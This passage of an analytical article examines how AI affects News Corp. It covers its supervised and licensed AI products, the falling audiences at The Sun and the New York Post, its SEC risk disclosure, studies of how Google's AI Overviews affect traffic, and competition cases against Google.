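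Those stories were not necessarily slop. They were mass-produced, and three minutes is not long for checking, but a list of the cheapest petrol stations in a suburb, taken from reliable price data, is accurate and useful, unlike the 26,000 posts about eggs. A short, relevant list of prices would do fairly well by the standards that Shaib and colleagues collected from experts.

The Wall Street Journal has been more cautious. In late 2024 it tested short summaries at the top of some articles, with a note telling readers that an AI tool had written them and an editor had checked them. A sensible definition of slop should exclude this kind of supervised use. In January 2026 the start-up Symbolic.ai announced that Dow Jones Newswires would use its software, which helps journalists with research and other tasks.

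Russell and colleagues provide an outside check on the Journal's use of AI. In the summer of 2025 Pangram flagged 0.7% of its news articles, far below the 9.1% for newspapers generally, and 5.0% of its opinion pieces. Across the three national papers they examined, much of the AI use in opinion pages came from guest contributors such as politicians and executives, while staff columnists hardly used it. The New York Post was one of only two outlets in a sample of 200 with a public policy forbidding AI-generated content. The Journal's news pages therefore seem to offer what Thomson was selling, at least on this measure and at that time. The Australian local stories show that the same can't be assumed of everything News Corp publishes.

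Dow Jones also sells an AI product that works much like those of the companies News Corp has sued. In 2024, Factiva, its news archive for businesses, added AI-written answers and summaries, which it produces by grounding. The legal difference is that Dow Jones got permission from thousands of publishers and pays them royalties when Factiva uses their work. Factiva is a good example of the paid market that Thomson wants, and it shows how much useful answers depend on other people's journalism. Dow Jones already owned The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, but still needed licences from thousands of other sources to make the product worth buying.

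## What AI is doing to News Corp's own audience

News Corp is probably losing some readers to AI, mostly at its free websites. The Sun lost a quarter of its monthly users in the year to June 2026 and the New York Post lost a seventh, while The Wall Street Journal and The Times gained subscribers. News Corp has told regulators that AI tools have already reduced its traffic. Google, which now answers many searches itself, is the company best placed to take its readers. But Thomson did not attack Google in August, and News Corp's AI lawsuits have been against much smaller companies.

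### What News Corp tells regulators

On 5 August 2026 Thomson told investors about an "exceptional" quarter with the highest profits on record. When an analyst asked about changes in web traffic, he gave no figures. Two days later, in its annual filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, News Corp wrote that AI-powered products "have, and may continue to, reduce traffic" to its websites and apps, along with engagement and subscriber demand. It said search engines and AI platforms were keeping users on their own pages instead of sending them to publishers. It also disclosed that some of its content licences, which it did not name, had ended without renewal.

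American law requires listed companies to describe the main risks to their business. Doing so also makes it harder for investors to argue that News Corp misled them if its shares fall because AI has taken its readers. Hardly anyone sues a company for warning about something that never happened, so News Corp's lawyers have good reason to list too many risks. A chief executive may not mislead investors either, but he can choose what to emphasise, and part of his job is to persuade them that the shares are worth buying.

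The word "have" is more informative than the general pessimism around it. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting a privacy problem as a possibility when it allegedly knew that one had already occurred. Companies therefore have a reason to admit what has already gone wrong. News Corp says its risk section makes no representation about whether any of the events have happened, but it would be odd to write that AI had reduced its traffic if it had seen no sign of this. News Corp doesn't say how much traffic it lost or which titles were affected.

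Thomson's confidence and the warning are compatible, because an AI product can need News Corp's articles and, by using them, give people less reason to visit the company's sites. But when News Corp's lawyers try to show in court that AI companies are harming its market, a defendant could reply by quoting Thomson on record profits.

### Fewer users, more subscribers

News Corp published these audience figures with its August results. The Journal's figures are averages for the three months to June, and the other subscriber figures are counts at the end of June.

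| Title | Measure | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | Monthly users | 87 million | 65 million | −25% |
| New York Post | Monthly users | 90 million | 77 million | −14% |
| The Wall Street Journal | Digital-only subscriptions | 4,126,000 | 4,465,000 | +8% |
| The Times and The Sunday Times | Digital subscribers | 640,000 | 681,000 | +6% |
| Australian newspapers | Digital subscribers | 993,000 | 981,000 | −1% |

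The Journal's digital-only subscriptions grew by about another 4% in the quarter to September, according to Editor and Publisher. Its account of the November results doesn't mention users of The Sun or the Post. Other subscription newspapers are growing too. The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the same three months (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*).

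The Journal's growth is less impressive when measured by revenue. News Corp attributes the growth to enterprise subscriptions, which companies, universities and other organisations buy for their staff or students. Digital subscriptions across Dow Jones's news titles rose 9% in the year to the June quarter, but the rounded percentages in the results imply that digital circulation revenue rose only about 4%. The average subscription therefore brought in less, perhaps because organisations that buy in bulk pay less per reader.

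### What else could explain the falls

One month's figures can mislead. The investment site Kalkine reports that The Sun had 80 million users in September 2024 and 77 million in September 2025. Between those dates, its audience rose to 87 million in June 2025, then fell by 10 million in three months. The Sun's count rose for most of the year after Google introduced AI summaries in Britain in August 2024. The Post had 103 million users in September 2024, shortly before a presidential election, and 94 million a year later. It has lost readers over the whole period, but some of them probably came for the election.

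The news in June 2026 doesn't explain The Sun's fall, since the men's football World Cup began that month and should have helped a newspaper known for its sports coverage. Changes at social networks and in Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, may have contributed. Both can send a tabloid many readers and then stop. Realtor.com, News Corp's American property site, also lost 6% of its users, which the company put down mainly to the economy and a focus on better-quality enquiries. Revenue at the business that runs it still rose 13%.

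The count is also imprecise. News Corp counts a user once a month for each browser and each device, so somebody who reads the Post on a phone app, in the phone's browser and on a laptop counts as three users. If that person stops opening Post articles from Google on the laptop, the count falls by one even though they still read the Post on their phone. The Sun counts users with software from Meta and the Post with software from Google, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

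Some visitors to News Corp's sites are bots. Tobitt (2026), in *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months*, reported that News UK, which publishes The Sun and The Times, was blocking 6% of its total traffic as bad bots. If such bots made up 6% of the users The Sun counted in 2025, and it stopped counting them in 2026, its audience would have appeared to fall by about 5 million. That is less than a quarter of the actual drop of 22 million, and the counting software may never have included the bots.

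### Why free titles are more exposed

A free title earns money each time somebody opens a page with advertisements. A subscription title earns most of its money from readers who have already paid, many of whom go straight to its app or website.

In an invented example, two newspapers each get 4 million visits a month, half of them from Google. AI summaries remove 40% of the Google visits, so each newspaper loses 800,000 visits, or 20%. One newspaper is free and earns 3 cents a visit from advertising, so its monthly income falls at once from $120,000 to $96,000.

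The other newspaper has 20,000 subscribers paying $10 a month. Each month 500 people cancel and 500 join, 250 of them after finding an article through Google. After the change, only 150 join that way, so it loses 100 subscribers a month. Its income falls by $1,000 in the first month. After a year it has 1,200 fewer subscribers, and its monthly income is down $12,000, or 6%. Subscriptions delay and reduce the damage, but a newspaper that new readers can't find will eventually shrink. Subscriptions bought by an employer are safer still, because nobody has to discover the newspaper through a search.

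News Corp as a whole is less exposed than its free titles, because advertising brought in only about 16% of its revenue in the June 2026 quarter. Its total advertising revenue rose 3% that quarter, to $363 million, according to AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026).

The division that publishes The Sun and the Post did worse. Its advertising revenue fell by $16 million over the year, and would have fallen by about $44 million without favourable exchange rates. But News Corp mainly blamed print advertising, so the loss of online users had not yet clearly damaged digital sales, possibly because visitors who open a single article from a search and leave are worth less to advertisers than regular readers.

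### Google's answers above the links

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. A language model writes these short summaries from pages in Google's index, and they appear above the ordinary search results. A person who searches for the closing date of the Calder Bridge, an invented example, can read it there without opening the newspaper's article. AI Mode, which Google added in 2025, replaces the usual page of results with a conversation.

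For a July 2025 study, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They made about 69,000 Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time.

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google shows them more often for long searches phrased as questions, and people may click less on those anyway because a line of text is enough. To address this problem, Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages where Google had not yet launched AI Overviews, and estimated that the feature reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. Their comparison is better evidence of cause than Pew's, although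 it covers an encyclopaedia rather than a newspaper.

Pew's figures still allow a rough upper estimate of the damage at that time. Suppose the summaries cause the whole difference between 15 clicks per 100 searches without a summary and 9 per 100 with one. If 18% of searches have a summary, as Pew found, people make 13.9 clicks per 100 searches instead of 15, a fall of 7%. If half of all searches had one, the fall would be 20%.

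Those falls apply only to visits from Google's search results. If those results brought in half of The Sun's users, even the higher figure would mean a loss of about 10% of its audience, well short of the 25% it lost. AI summaries could explain a substantial part of The Sun's fall only if Google now shows them much more often than it did in March 2025, or if they now discourage clicks more. Some of the other lost readers may have switched to chatbots.

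Google rejected Pew's study as flawed and based on an unrepresentative set of searches. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that total clicks from Google's ordinary results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people don't quickly return to the search page. Google did not publish the data behind these claims. Reid may well have been right about the whole web. But she also said that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, so news sites could have lost visitors to sites like Reddit even if total clicks stayed level.

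### The trouble with blocking Google

News Corp uses paywalls and software that blocks AI crawlers, but these are hard to use against Google without losing readers. Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocks it will largely disappear from the dominant search engine.

Google offered narrower controls, but in January 2026 neither of the main ones solved the problem. Google-Extended let a publisher keep its articles out of training for Google's Gemini models, but not out of AI Overviews, because Google treated those as part of search. A "nosnippet" instruction kept a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removed the excerpt under the page's ordinary link, which made people less likely to click.

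The newspaper with the bridge story therefore has two poor options. If it lets Google summarise the article, some readers won't visit. If it refuses, Google can answer from a competitor's report of the same facts, and the newspaper loses those readers anyway, along with some who would have clicked through to its article.

### Lawsuits and regulators

Other publishers have challenged this arrangement under competition law. Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google in Washington in February 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, followed in September. Penske argues that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply articles for AI answers, because any that refuse would lose their search traffic. Google called the claims meritless and said AI Overviews send traffic to a wider variety of sites.

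These cases have an advantage over a copyright suit because the publishers don't have to show that each summary copied an author's wording. They do have to show that Google has market power and abused it. Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search helps them show the first. But in September 2025, when he decided what Google had to change, he declined to order the AI opt-out that the US Justice Department had requested for publishers.

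In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google was using publishers' articles for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying fairly, and without letting publishers opt out and still appear in search results. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google said the complaint behind the investigation risked stifling innovation in a competitive market.

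Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google runs its search engine. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews while remaining in ordinary results. Google said it was exploring such a control.

An opt-out would help News Corp mainly as a bargaining tool, and would work much better if most British newspapers used it together. The British proposal offered publishers choice and clear credit, but did not require Google to pay them.

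### Google's test of what news is worth

Google has tried to measure how much it would lose without news. Starting in November 2024, it hid results from EU news publishers from 1% of its users in eight countries, including Italy, Poland and Spain, for about two and a half months. In March 2025 it reported that these users' activity on Google had fallen by 0.8% and that its search advertising revenue had not measurably changed.

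This result is plausible because Google earns its money from searches such as "car insurance", where companies pay to appear, and few want to advertise beside a search about a bridge closure. It weakens publishers' argument that Google owes them a large share of its advertising income.

The test has limits. Google designed and ran it while negotiating with European publishers over payments. Users could still find news from outside the EU, and ten weeks may be too short for them to change their habits. Somebody who can no longer find news on Google might eventually use another search engine to search for insurance too. Google also removed links only from search results and did not remove articles from the material behind AI answers. It measured its revenue rather than the quality of what users read. A similar test with AI Overviews would come much closer to testing Thomson's remark about slop.

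### Why sue smaller companies first

News Corp has not explained why it went to court against Perplexity and Brave but not Google, so any reason is an inference. It might think the cases against Perplexity and Brave are easier to win. News Corp accused Brave of hiding its crawlers, but it knowingly lets Google's in because it wants the readers Google sends. Google could therefore argue that News Corp consented to at least some of the copying.

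News Corp and Google also do a lot of business together. In 2021 they announced a three-year agreement under which Google would make "significant payments" for News Corp's journalism. In its 2026 filing, News Corp names Google as its supplier of office software and other business services. News Corp also sells advertising with tools that large technology platforms control. Stephanie Layser, a former News Corp executive, testified in a 2024 American competition trial that the company felt unable to stop using Google's advertising software. There is no evidence that Google would punish a publisher for suing, and retaliating would be reckless while regulators are watching it. But News Corp might still avoid a long fight with a company it relies on for readers, advertising and office software.

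News Corp may also hope to sell Google a licence. Google has signed agreements with other publishers, and it could be one of the unnamed companies that Thomson said were in advanced talks. A public accusation of theft would not help those talks, although Thomson has insulted companies and then negotiated with them.

News Corp also loses little by waiting. If Penske or the European Commission wins, News Corp can use the result without having paid for the case. The usual time limit for American competition claims is four years, so News Corp would normally have until May 2028 to sue over the earliest harm from AI Overviews. A win against Perplexity could raise the price of a licence for every AI company, including Google. It would do much less to bring readers back to The Sun, because few are likely to have left for Perplexity.
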